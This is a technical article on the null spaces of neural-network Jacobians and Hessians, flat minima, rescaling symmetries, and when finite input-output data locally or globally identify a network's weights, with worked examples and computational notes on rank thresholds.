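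which is the squared error of the linear network f(x) = w₁w₂x on the single input 1 with target 1. Its Jacobian is (w₂, w₁), and its Hessian has rows (w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 1) and (2w₁w₂ − 1, w₁²). The off-diagonal entry is the sum of w₁w₂ from JᵀJ and w₁w₂ − 1 from the residual.

| Weights | Residual | Null directions of J | Eigenvalues of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) | 2 and 0 |
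| (2, ½) | 0 | (4, −1) | 4.25 and 0 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | (1, −1) | 11 and −3 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | all | 1 and −1 |

The first two points fit the target, and at both the zero eigenvalue belongs to the null direction. At the origin J = 0, so every direction is null, but the loss still curves. A step of t(1, 1) changes the output to t², which is closer to the target, so the loss falls, while a step of t(1, −1) changes the output to −t² and the loss rises.

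The point (2, 2) is regular, so the output and the loss stay constant along a curved path through it, w₁w₂ = 4. The straight line along (1, −1) leaves this path at second order. Since the gradient at (2, 2) is not zero, this departure changes the loss at second order, and the curvature along the line is −3. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) illustrates the same effect with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which is constant on circles around the origin. The curvature in the y direction is zero at the minimum (1, 0) and 12 at (2, 0), although the y direction is tangent to a circle of constant loss at both points.

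The effect disappears where the gradient is zero. At a regular point with zero gradient, every null direction v of J is also a null direction of the Hessian, even if the network does not fit its targets. Weights near such a point produce outputs that form a smooth surface, and the columns of J span its tangent space. All nearby weights on the fibre produce the same point of this surface, so their Jacobians have the same column space. Since the gradient is zero, g is perpendicular to that space, so the gradient is zero along the nearby fibre. Differentiating the gradient along the fibre in the direction v gives ∇²Lv = 0.

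For example, suppose the training set contains the input 1 twice, with conflicting targets 0 and 2. The best output is 1, which leaves residuals of 1 and −1. Their contributions to the second term cancel, so the null direction stays flat. The loss can therefore curve along a null direction only if the gradient is nonzero, as at (2, 2), or if the point is singular, as at the origin.

### Flat directions that change the outputs

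The loss can also be flat along directions that are not null. For example, adding the same number to all of a classifier's class scores, called logits, does not change the softmax probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class, so this shift changes the outputs but not the loss. In the Hessian formula, the vector of ones is therefore in the null space of H, and any weight change that raises all the logits equally is in the null space of JᵀHJ but not in the null space of J.

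One such change adds the same number to all the outgoing weights of one neuron in the last hidden layer. The loss is constant along this straight line from any starting point. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, concludes that a network with h neurons in its last hidden layer has at least h zero Hessian eigenvalues everywhere, whether or not the gradient is zero. Rescaling symmetries don't guarantee this, because their directions change from point to point.

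The 65 null directions that Belrose and Scherlis found on white noise are of this kind. They were null only because the experiment used log-probabilities as the outputs. With logits as the outputs, the same directions are no longer in the kernel of J, but the loss is still flat along them.

Confident, correct predictions make the loss approximately flat. With two classes and a single logit z in favour of the correct one, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and H is s(1 − s), where s is the probability of the correct class. H is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.000045 at z = 10, and raising the logit from 10 to 11 lowers the loss by less than 0.00003. If a network classifies all its training examples correctly and this confidently, g and H are both close to zero and the loss can look flat in almost every direction.

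Zero curvature at one point does not imply a constant loss. The loss ½(w² − 3)² has a second derivative of zero at w = 1, where the two terms of the Hessian cancel. But the Jacobian of the output w² is 2 there and the gradient of the loss is −4, so moving w changes both the output and the loss.

In ReLU networks, some directions can look flat because of how curvature is measured. Arjevani considers the average of ReLU(x − w) over inputs x from a standard normal distribution. For each x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero except at the corner, so software that averages second derivatives over a sample returns zero. But the average function is curved, because raising w moves inputs from the active side of the corner to the inactive side. Its second derivative is the normal density at w, which is about 0.40 at w = 0. In a training loss, the missing curvature is part of the outputs'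 second derivative with respect to the weights. This is multiplied by g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so it contributes nothing when the network fits its targets exactly.

### Do training steps move along null directions?

The gradient Jᵀg is perpendicular to every null vector, so a plain gradient step has no component in the null space of the current J, whatever the residuals are. The same is true of a step on a small batch of training data, because the rows for the batch are among the rows of J.

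Several steps together can still produce a small drift between equivalent networks, because J changes after each step. In the two-weight example, one gradient step of size η multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², where e is the residual, whereas gradient flow would keep this difference constant.

Common changes to the update rule have larger effects. At the point (2, 1), for example, the residual is 1, the gradient is (1, 2) and the null direction is (2, −1).

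Weight decay adds a step of −ηλθ, where λ is its strength. The inner product of θ = (2, 1) with the null vector is 3, so this step has a component along the null direction, which shrinks w₁ relative to w₂. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights u, the corresponding inner product is ‖w‖² + b² − ‖u‖². Weight decay therefore pushes the neuron towards a balance between ‖w‖² + b² and ‖u‖².

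Weight decay also gives the null direction some curvature. Adding (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the example's loss, with λ between 0 and 1, moves the minimum to w₁ = w₂ = √(1 − λ), or the same point with both signs reversed. The Hessian's eigenvalues there are 2 − 2λ and 2λ, with 2λ along the null direction. Half of the 2λ comes directly from the penalty and half from the residual that the penalty creates.

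Momentum replaces the gradient with a running combination of past gradients. Each was perpendicular to the null space at its own step, but the null space may have rotated since. A first step from (2, 1) with step size 0.1 leads to (1.9, 0.8), where the null direction is (1.9, −0.8). The old gradient (1, 2) now has a component of about 0.15 along that direction, or 6.5% of the gradient's length. If the outputs were linear in the parameters, J would stay constant and momentum would never move the weights along the null space.

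Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each entry of the gradient by an estimate of its typical size. Adam's first step changes every weight with a nonzero gradient by nearly the same amount, so at (2, 1) the step is along (1, 1) instead of (1, 2). The component of this step along the null direction is 32% of the step's length. A step can have such a component even when J is constant, because rescaling the entries of a vector by different amounts does not preserve right angles.

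In the 2024 experiments described earlier, Belrose and Scherlis measured how much training stretches or shrinks small changes in the initial weights, and found about 3,000 directions that training leaves nearly untouched. For a quadratic loss under gradient flow, training for time t multiplies a small change along a direction with curvature c by e⁻ᶜᵗ. This factor is 1 for a flat direction, less than 1 for positive curvature and greater than 1 for negative curvature.

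The factors for the nearly untouched directions were extremely close to 1, even though the researchers trained with momentum. About 500 other factors were well above 1, which the researchers attribute to the nonconvexity of the loss, and about 750 were below 1. The nearly untouched directions overlapped strongly with the near-null directions of J at initialization, but there were only about 600 near-null directions, too few to account for most of the 3,000 nearly untouched ones.

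The researchers also retrained the network with its weights restricted to certain directions. Training failed when they allowed only the directions with factors closest to 1, unless they included about 4,000 of them. Training worked essentially as well as usual when they excluded only the untouched directions.

### How many flat directions does a solution have?

The oldest dimension count considered here is for networks that fit their training data exactly. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves that if the activation is smooth, the inputs are distinct and p > nk, then the parameter vectors with zero loss generically form a smooth surface of dimension p − nk. At each point of this surface, the Hessian of the squared error has nk positive eigenvalues and p − nk zero eigenvalues. The proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that for almost every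 list of targets, J has full rank nk wherever the network fits them exactly.

"Generically" means that the result may require an arbitrarily small change to the targets. For the network w₁w₂x with input 1 and target 0, the zero-loss set is two crossing lines. Changing the target to 0.001 turns it into a smooth curve of the expected dimension, 2 − 1 = 1.

The surface may also be empty. The network w₁w₂w₃x fits the targets 1 and 2 on the inputs 1 and 2 whenever w₁w₂w₃ = 1. These solutions form a surface of dimension 2, although p − nk is 1. Changing the second target to 2.001 leaves no solutions, so the theorem remains true but gives no information about the original problem. For networks with one output, Cooper shows that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and the activation is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive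 ones.

*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the count for networks with several outputs. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) suggests using Cooper's result to extend its own bounds to smooth activations. The count does not apply directly to cross-entropy loss, because that loss never reaches zero at finite weights.

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, do not require a perfect fit, but their exact results are for linear networks. Let r be the rank of the input data, K the number of outputs, M the total number of hidden neurons and L the number of weight matrices. Let q be the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. For squared error and weight matrices of maximal rank,

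rank of J = q(r + K − q),
rank of the Hessian = 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K).

The first formula is a theorem. The second matched the ranks that Singh and colleagues measured at initialization, but they proved only a slightly larger upper bound.

A linear network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and full-rank input data has 260 weights and q = 3.

| | Rank | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| J | 3 × (10 + 3 − 3) = 30 | 230 |
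| Hessian at initialization | 120 − 18 + 39 = 141 | 119 |
| Hessian at zero residual | 30 | 230 |

At initialization, the null space of J has 111 more dimensions than the null space of the Hessian, so many null directions of J are not null directions of the Hessian. As the residuals shrink, the second term of the Hessian approaches zero. If the weight matrices keep their maximal rank, the two null spaces coincide once the fit is perfect.

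*Depth, Not Data* (2026) obtained the same form of count for the Gauss-Newton part in deep linear networks and divided the nonzero eigenvalues into two groups. For this example, its formulas give 9 large eigenvalues and 21 smaller ones. If the singular values of the weights are nearly equal, the large eigenvalues are about L times the size of the smaller ones, or about twice the size here.

ReLU networks have far fewer exact null directions than linear networks, but many of the directions that are no longer null remain nearly flat. Kühn and Rosenow studied this change in a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and no biases. Its activation multiplies negative inputs by 1 − ε, so it is linear at ε = 0 and a ReLU at ε = 1. In the linear case, the Hessian at a perfect fit has 460 eigenvalues, of which 400 are zero. As ε increases, the 20 that correspond to rescalings stay at zero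 and nearly all the others grow in proportion to ε². At ε = 1 there are 63 large eigenvalues, 377 small ones and 20 zeros.

They also trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10 images, rescaled so that 100 input directions carried most of the variation. The softmax reduces the 10 outputs to 9 effective ones, so a linear network would have 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature. Apart from 9 outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian were almost orthogonal to the linear network's flat directions. The researchers computed only the first 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered about 95% of the linear network's 900-dimensional space of curved directions. Without the rescaling, the boundary between curved and flat directions was gradual.

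A shortage of training data cannot explain all this flatness. Arjevani points out that large null spaces persist when there are more samples than parameters, and also in the Hessian of the expected loss. In most of the paper's settings, the known continuous symmetries account for only a vanishing fraction of the Hessian's null space. Arjevani relates the observed spectrum to a nearby configuration with a more symmetric Hessian, which can be reached, for example, by removing some biases or changing the data distribution. For one family of minima of a three-layer network that classifies points from k Gaussian clusters, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero at that configuration.

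The evidence for large language models is less direct. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) approximated the Hessian of the loss for a version of Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics, with respect to only the singular values of its weight matrices. The eigenvalues decayed roughly as a power law, which suggests many near-flat directions. But the calculation ignored all interactions between layers, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) found that such block-diagonal approximations can have errors as large as the Hessian itself.

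Granziol and Juarev estimated Hessian spectra without this approximation for models with up to about 100 billion parameters. The Hessian of OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters had extremely large negative eigenvalues on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy has no negative eigenvalues, so these must come from the second term of the Hessian. The model is therefore not at a minimum of the loss on that text, and the null directions of J may not be flat.

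### Rescaling, sharpness and generalization

Flat minima attracted interest because they might explain why some networks perform well on new data. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), early researchers argued that the weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so they take less information to describe and the network should overfit less.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) object in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, the points (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give f(x) = x, but the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at the first and 4.25 at the second. It is 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and grows without limit along the curve. The other eigenvalue is zero everywhere on the curve.

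In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights by a diagonal matrix with positive entries changes the Hessian from ∇²L to D∇²LD, where D is the diagonal matrix of the reciprocals of those entries. Since D is invertible, the rank and nullity stay the same, but Dinh and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue and the trace can become arbitrarily large. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can grow together.

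Two other measures have similar problems. One is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays below some threshold. In the example, the region with loss below 0.005 is the strip where w₁w₂ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Its area between w₁ = a and w₁ = b is 0.2·log(b/a), which grows without limit as b/a increases, so every solution is infinitely flat by this measure. The other measure is the highest loss within a small distance of the minimum. At (0.01, 100), a step of length 0.01 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

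However, rescaling cannot make every minimum flat. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalue is always at least 2. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) adds that rescaling whole layers does not change the ratio of curvatures between two weights in the same layer, so some sharp minima stay sharp. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* notes in response that rescaling single neurons can still change the flatness measures.

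The Hessian's eigenvalues also change when one describes the same weights in different coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues solve this related problem by using G⁻¹∇²L, where G is the matrix that defines lengths in weight space. At a minimum, the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of this product do not depend on the coordinates, provided that G is transformed along with the Hessian. This does not remove the difference between (1, 1) and (2, ½), which are separate points in the same weight space. They explicitly leave symmetries between such points to future work.

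Dinh and colleagues accept the empirical finding that, among minima reached by standard training, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. Their examples do not contradict it, because ordinary training may rarely reach extreme rescalings such as (0.01, 100). But the examples show that a minimum can generalize well without low curvature, and that a correlation between curvature and generalization depends on how one chooses among equivalent weights.

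The nullity and the learning coefficient both avoid the rescaling problem, but the nullity may not distinguish solutions that generalize well from those that don't. Every solution on Cooper's zero-loss surface where J has full rank has p − nk flat directions. These solutions can still behave differently on new inputs, as Kim's experiment with modular addition showed. The number of flat directions can therefore help predict generalization only when it varies between solutions, and among exact fits it varies only if the Jacobian has lower rank at some of them.

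## When does the rank of the Jacobian show that weights are locally identifiable?

If many nearby weight settings give the same outputs, nobody can tell from those outputs which setting a network has. This matters to a company that keeps its model's weights secret, and to an attacker who queries the model to copy it. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, 2022) give both concerns as reasons to ask when a finite set of inputs and outputs determines the weights.

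Symmetric copies of a network always have the same outputs, so a definition of identifiability has to state which symmetries it ignores. A parameter vector θ is locally identifiable from a set of inputs if every sufficiently close parameter vector with the same outputs on those inputs is a symmetric copy of θ. It is globally identifiable if every parameter vector with those outputs is a symmetric copy of θ. Either property is generic if it holds for all parameter vectors outside a set of zero volume.

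For example, the network f(x) = w²x computes the function 9x only when w is 3 or −3. The weight 3 is therefore locally identifiable. It is globally identifiable only if changing the sign of w counts as a symmetry.

### Rothenberg's theorem

The rank test for local identifiability comes from econometrics. A statistical model assigns a probability distribution over possible data to each parameter vector. Its Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive that distribution is to small changes in θ:

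I(θ) = the average of ∇log P(y | θ) · ∇log P(y | θ)ᵀ over data y from the model at θ.

*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) showed that θ is locally identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix at θ is nonsingular, under weak regularity conditions that include the matrix having constant rank near θ. θ is not locally identifiable if a continuous symmetry of the model moves it.

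To apply the theorem to a network, suppose we observe its outputs with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, so that y = F(θ) + e. Then

log P(y | θ) = −‖y − F(θ)‖²/(2τ²) + constant,

and its gradient at θ is Jᵀe/τ². The average of eeᵀ is τ² times the identity matrix, so

I(θ) = Jᵀ(τ²·identity)J/τ⁴ = JᵀJ/τ².

JᵀJ has the same kernel as J, so the Fisher matrix is nonsingular exactly when J has rank p. We can also see why the theorem is true in this case. If J has rank p, then p of the outputs have linearly independent gradients, and by the inverse function theorem these outputs determine θ among nearby parameter vectors. If the rank is constant near θ but less than p, the constant rank theorem gives a curve through θ along which the outputs don't change.

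The first half of this argument works at any θ, but the second half needs a regular point. For example, if a model has a single weight w and output w³, the output determines w everywhere, yet J = 3w² is zero at w = 0. The rank is 1 at every other weight, so w = 0 is a singular point and Rothenberg's theorem does not apply there. Full rank is therefore sufficient for local identifiability but not necessary. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a note that shares its main title with Rothenberg's paper, makes the same point with a normal variable whose mean is w².

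The zero in the Jacobian still makes w harder to estimate. If each measurement of w³ has noise with standard deviation τ, the average of N measurements has an error of about τ/√N. When the true w is 0, the cube root of that average has an error proportional to N^(−1/6). Halving the error in w then takes 64 times as much data, compared with 4 times at a regular point with full rank.

### Fixing the scale of each ReLU neuron

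A ReLU network with H hidden neurons never passes Rothenberg's test, because rescaling limits the rank of J to p − H. One can remove the rescalings first to check whether the weights are undetermined in any other way.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues do this by fixing one outgoing weight of each hidden neuron at its current value. They choose the weight with the largest absolute value, which is zero only if all the neuron's outgoing weights are. Fixing these weights excludes no nearby function, because one can rescale any nearby parameter vector until the chosen weights have their fixed values. This leaves p − H free parameters and removes the fixed weights' H columns from the Jacobian.

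Removing these columns does not lower the rank. Given any weight change, we can add rescaling vectors that cancel its effect on the fixed weights, starting with the last hidden layer and working backwards. The rescaling vectors are in the kernel of J, so the output changes stay the same. The remaining p − H columns can therefore produce every output change that J can produce. They are independent exactly when

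rank J = p − H,

and this is the paper's sufficient condition for local identifiability up to rescaling. The condition applies to a particular finite set of inputs, which need not be random or specially designed. It assumes that every hidden neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight or bias, and that θ is not on a boundary between activation patterns.

The rank can reach p − H only if there are at least p − H outputs. The digit classifier has 407,050 parameters and 512 hidden neurons, so p − H is 406,538. Each image gives ten class scores, so an attacker would need at least 40,654 images to pass the test.

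### Outputs as sums over paths

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues derive their conditions by rewriting the network as a sum over paths. A path starts at an input or at the bias of a hidden neuron, and passes through one neuron in each later layer until it reaches an output. It has two numbers:

- Its value is the product of the weights along it, times the bias if it starts at one.
- Its activation is zero if any hidden neuron on it is inactive. Otherwise it is the input's value for a path that starts at an input, and 1 for a path that starts at a bias.

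Each output bias counts as a path of its own, with activation 1. Every output of the network is then the sum of value times activation over the paths that lead to it. Let φ(θ) be the list of all path values, and let A be the matrix of activations on the chosen inputs. Then F(θ) = Aφ(θ), and the argument runs as follows:

1. A small enough change to θ does not alter the activation pattern, so A stays fixed and the outputs are a linear function of the path values.
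2. Rescaling a neuron leaves every path value unchanged, because the factors cancel. Conversely, two nearby parameter vectors with the same path values differ only by rescaling.
3. The path values that the architecture can produce form a smooth surface of dimension p − H.
4. A nearby network has the same outputs exactly when its path values differ from φ(θ) by a vector in the null space of A. These vectors, added to φ(θ), form a flat space through that point.
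5. Therefore θ is locally identifiable exactly when the surface and the flat space meet only at φ(θ), within some small distance of it.

The last step is an exact criterion, but it is hard to check because the surface is curved. The rank condition uses the surface's tangent space at φ(θ) instead. If rank J = p − H, the tangent space meets the flat space only at φ(θ), and near φ(θ) the surface also meets the flat space only at that point.

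The paper's necessary condition also uses the rank of A. The outputs depend on θ only through Aφ(θ), so the rank of J cannot exceed the rank of A. If the two ranks are equal but below p − H, then θ is not locally identifiable. This is because A stays fixed near θ, so J already has the highest rank it can have there, and its rank is constant nearby. The constant rank theorem then gives a curve of networks that have the same outputs but are not rescalings of θ.

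This leaves the case where rank J is below both p − H and the rank of A. The tangent space then shares a line with the flat space, but the surface could still curve away from it, as in the w³ example. Such exceptions are rare because, for ReLU networks, the rank of J is constant around almost every θ. By the same theorem, almost every θ where rank J is below p − H is not locally identifiable. The rank of A is needed only to prove this for a particular θ. Computing it can take a lot of computation because A has one column per path for each output, and an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons has about 21 million paths to each output. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave finding an efficient method as an open problem.

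### A network with five path values

The seven-parameter network f(x) = ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1 has p − H = 5 path values: ra, rb, sc, sd and q. The table lists the activations of these path values and the network's outputs on five inputs.

| Input | ra | rb | sc | sd | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
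| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

If we know which neurons are active, the outputs give five linear equations. The first two rows differ by sc = −1 and the last two by ra = 2. Substituting these leaves sd + q = 5, rb + q = −4 and rb + sd + q = 0, so rb = −5, sd = 4 and q = 1. If we set both outgoing weights to 1, we get a = 2, b = −5, c = −1 and d = 4. The rank is 5, so these inputs identify the weights locally up to rescaling.

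Now replace the input 3 with 0. No input is left between 2.5 and 4, where both neurons are active, and the ranks of J and A both fall to 4. The necessary condition fails, so the weights are not locally identifiable. In fact, every network of the form

fₜ(x) = ReLU(2x − 5 + t) + ReLU(−x + 4 + t) + 1 − t

with t between −2 and 1 has the same outputs on 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6.

The same family shows why local identifiability does not imply global identifiability. With the input 3 restored, small values of t other than zero are ruled out, since f₀(3) = 3 and fₜ(3) = 3 + t. But as t falls from 0 to −2, the output at 3 drops to 2 and then rises back to 3. The network at t = −2,

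ReLU(2x − 7) + ReLU(−x + 2) + 3,

therefore matches all five outputs in the table. It is neither a rescaled nor a reordered copy of the original, and it computes a different function: at x = 2.5 its output is 3 instead of 2.5. The Jacobian at the original weights contains no information about this distant alternative.

Testing every possible input would rule out that network but not the copy with its two neurons swapped. So weights can be globally identifiable only up to reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar proved that nearly every ReLU architecture has an open set of weights that are globally identifiable in this sense.

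In the MNIST experiments by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues described earlier, the rank usually reached p − H on Gaussian noise but was lower on real images. So an attacker could learn more about these networks' weights by querying them with noise than with real images.

### Smooth activations

Typical tanh networks have only discrete symmetries (reordering neurons and flipping their signs), so Rothenberg's test applies to them without any repair.

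Sussmann settled the global question for one hidden layer in 1992. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, restate his result. A network is irreducible if it meets three conditions:

- No hidden neuron has incoming weights that are all zero.
- No hidden neuron has outgoing weights that are all zero.
- No two hidden neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

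If two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons and differ only by reordering and sign flips. With h hidden neurons there are 2ʰ·h! equivalent weight settings (about 3.7 billion for h = 10), all of which are isolated points.

The Fisher matrix is singular exactly when at least one of the same three conditions fails. Fukumizu proved this in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, which are shifted and rescaled tanh neurons, assuming the inputs have positive density everywhere.

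In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) extended the result to any number of layers. On enough inputs, J has rank p exactly when the three conditions hold in every hidden layer. If any condition fails, some weights can be varied without changing the network's function. For instance, a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero has a constant output, so the next layer's biases can absorb any change to its outgoing weights. For an ordinary tanh network tested on all inputs, full rank is therefore necessary and sufficient for local identifiability, and exceptions like w³ do not occur.

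Deep tanh networks can also be identified globally, under conditions that typical weights meet. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that perfect knowledge of such a network's outputs determines its depth, widths, weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips. Fefferman and Markel list the conditions in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. All weights and biases must be nonzero, and the biases within a layer must have different absolute values. The ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron must not equal a fraction p/q, where p and q are integers and q is below a certain limit.

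The proof extends the input from real to complex numbers, where the tanh function has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. For a network with one input, the poles of a first-layer neuron are evenly spaced along a line. Their spacing gives the size of the neuron's weight, and their position gives its bias, up to a common sign. Infinitely many poles of second-layer neurons accumulate around each of these poles, and the pattern repeats with each further layer. The number of levels of accumulation gives the depth, and the arrangement at each level gives that layer's weights. The condition on ratios is there because evenly spaced sets can be ambiguous when combined. For example, the odd and even integers together are the same as a single sequence of all integers.

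Fefferman's theorem requires the outputs on all inputs, but Grohs and Trödler show that almost every choice of 2p + 1 inputs is enough to distinguish all functions that the architecture can compute. Wherever the three conditions hold, the outputs on them also determine the weights up to reordering and sign flips. The number 2p + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of parameter vectors has 2p coordinates, and each typical input removes at least one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions but agree on every input so far. After 2p + 1 inputs, no such pairs remain.

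ReLU networks have no universal finite set of inputs like this. The functions f₀ and f₋₂ from the previous example differ only between 2 and 4. Given any finite set of inputs, we can shrink and shift both functions so that they differ only between two neighboring inputs and agree on the whole set.

With a sine activation, unlike with tanh, adding 2π to a bias leaves the function unchanged, so there are infinitely many equivalent networks even where J has full rank. In *Local identifiability of networks with nonlinear node dynamics*, Vanelli and Hendrickx prove a weaker but broader result for networks without biases. For almost all analytic activations that are zero at zero, almost all weights are locally identifiable. One exception is the linear activation, whose networks have continuous symmetries.

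### Polynomial activations

If the activation raises its input to a power r, rescaling returns. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, call an architecture finitely identifiable if typical weights have only finitely many equivalents, apart from rescaling and reordering. For networks without biases, they state a rank criterion: the architecture is finitely identifiable if and only if

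rank J = p − H

at typical weights.

This rank is the same as for ReLU networks, but here it also limits the number of equivalent parameter vectors far away, because a system of polynomial equations can have only finitely many isolated solutions. Since the outputs are polynomials in the weights, finding this rank at one parameter vector proves that almost all others have it too.

The paper's running example has three inputs, two hidden neurons that square their input, and two outputs. It has 10 weights, so the required rank is 8. Typical weights are globally identifiable, meaning that the function determines them up to rescaling and reordering. This holds whenever the second weight matrix is invertible and the first has rank 2.

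If we remove one output, the network has 8 weights and its Jacobian would need rank 6. But the network then computes a quadratic form given by a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most 2. Such matrices form a set of dimension 5, so the Jacobian's rank is at most 5. The missing dimension corresponds to a rotation-like change that mixes the two hidden neurons without changing the output. With two outputs, a change of this kind that preserves one output generally alters the other.

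A condition from Usevich and colleagues covers both cases. For m inputs, h hidden neurons and k outputs, with m and h at least 2, a network with one hidden layer is globally identifiable at typical weights if

r ≥ (2h − min(k, h)) / (min(h, m) − 1).

For the network with two outputs, the right-hand side is 2, so squaring is enough. With one output it is 3, so cubing is enough. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

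For deeper networks, the paper proves that the whole network is finitely identifiable if each pair of successive layers is finitely identifiable on its own. When testing a pair, its number of inputs is reduced to the smallest width up to that point, because a narrow layer limits how freely the signals after it can vary.

### Recovering weights from noisy outputs

A rank is a whole number, so it cannot distinguish weights that are easy to recover from weights that are barely determined. Suppose J has full rank after fixing the neurons' scales, and v is a direction of unit length with singular value σ. For small Gaussian noise, the least-squares estimate of the weights has an error along v with standard deviation

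τ/σ.

This follows from the Fisher matrix JᵀJ/τ². Its inverse gives the variance of the estimate and has the eigenvalue τ²/σ² along v. As σ approaches zero, the error grows without limit, but the rank does not change until σ reaches zero.

In the seven-parameter network, the outputs at 1 and 2 determine the path value sc, which is the slope on the left. We estimate it as the difference between the two noisy outputs, with a standard deviation of 1.4τ. If we replace the input 1 with 1.99, the rank is still 5, but we must divide the difference by 0.01, so the standard deviation rises to 141τ.

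Weight errors along near-null directions barely affect the outputs on the tested inputs, so the recovered network still fits the data well. But its prediction at x = −10 has a standard deviation of about 1,700τ, compared with 16τ for the original inputs. If a direction is near-null on all inputs of interest, the function can still be recovered on those inputs even though the weights are hard to recover.

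For tanh networks, Grohs and Trödler bound the error in the function. Consider a closed and bounded set of weights that meet the three conditions, and a bounded region of inputs. For almost every choice of 2p + 1 inputs from that region, there is a positive constant δ such that any two of these networks satisfy

largest difference on the chosen inputs ≥ δ · largest difference on the whole region.

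If the measurements are accurate to within ε and the recovered network fits them to within η, its error anywhere in the region is at most (ε + η)/δ. For nearby networks, the proof gives a δ proportional to the smallest singular value of a square block of J, so near-null directions weaken the guarantee. The theorem shows that δ is positive but gives no useful lower bound.

Noise could also make distant weights fit almost as well as the true ones. Bioli and colleagues rule out one form of this problem for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If the functions computed by a sequence of networks approach that of an irreducible network with the same number of neurons, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Near a function that fewer neurons could compute, the weights can grow without limit, as in the earlier example where the outputs shrink to zero.

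Weights can be difficult to find even when the outputs determine them. Grohs and Trödler prove that gradient descent recovers the weights of a tanh network from exact outputs if it starts close enough to them. Near-null directions slow it down, because each step of size α multiplies a small error along a direction with singular value σ by 1 − ασ², which is close to 1 when σ is small. Grohs and Trödler's earlier work shows that when the outputs are rounded, under certain assumptions about the architecture and the rounding, the worst-case root-mean-square error of any method falls no faster than 1/√m with the number of samples m, until m reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth.

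## How is the null space computed, and what counts as zero?

A singular value of J that is zero in exact arithmetic usually comes out as a small positive number on a computer, because the computer rounds every entry of J. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold below which singular values count as zero. In large networks, J does not even fit in memory.

### Building J and counting its singular values

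Backpropagation computes the gradient of a single number with respect to all the weights. To get one row of J, we run it on one output for one input instead of on the loss. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues built J for their MNIST classifiers this way, batching the images for speed. They then computed its rank with a standard NumPy or PyTorch function.

Such a function computes the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of J and counts those above a tolerance. A full singular value decomposition also gives p perpendicular unit vectors in weight space. The vectors with σᵢ = 0, together with any that have no corresponding singular value because J has fewer rows than columns, form a basis of the null space.

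For the MNIST network with 25,720 parameters, using 6,000 images and 10 outputs gives J 60,000 rows and about 1.5 billion entries, which take up 6 GB in single precision. Building J takes 60,000 backward passes of roughly 100,000 operations each, or 6 billion operations. Finding its singular values takes on the order of 60,000 × 25,720², or 40 trillion, operations. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that computing the rank, rather than building J, limits the size of network they can study.

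The default tolerance in both NumPy and PyTorch is the largest singular value, σ₁, times the larger dimension of the matrix times the machine precision, which is the relative spacing of stored numbers. For this J, the tolerance is 0.7% of σ₁ in single precision and about 10⁻¹¹ of σ₁ in double precision, so a singular value equal to a thousandth of σ₁ counts as zero in single precision but not in double. Converting a finished single-precision J to double precision makes the problem worse, because rounding errors have already turned exact zeros into values of around 10⁻⁷ times σ₁, and the stricter tolerance would count them all towards the rank.

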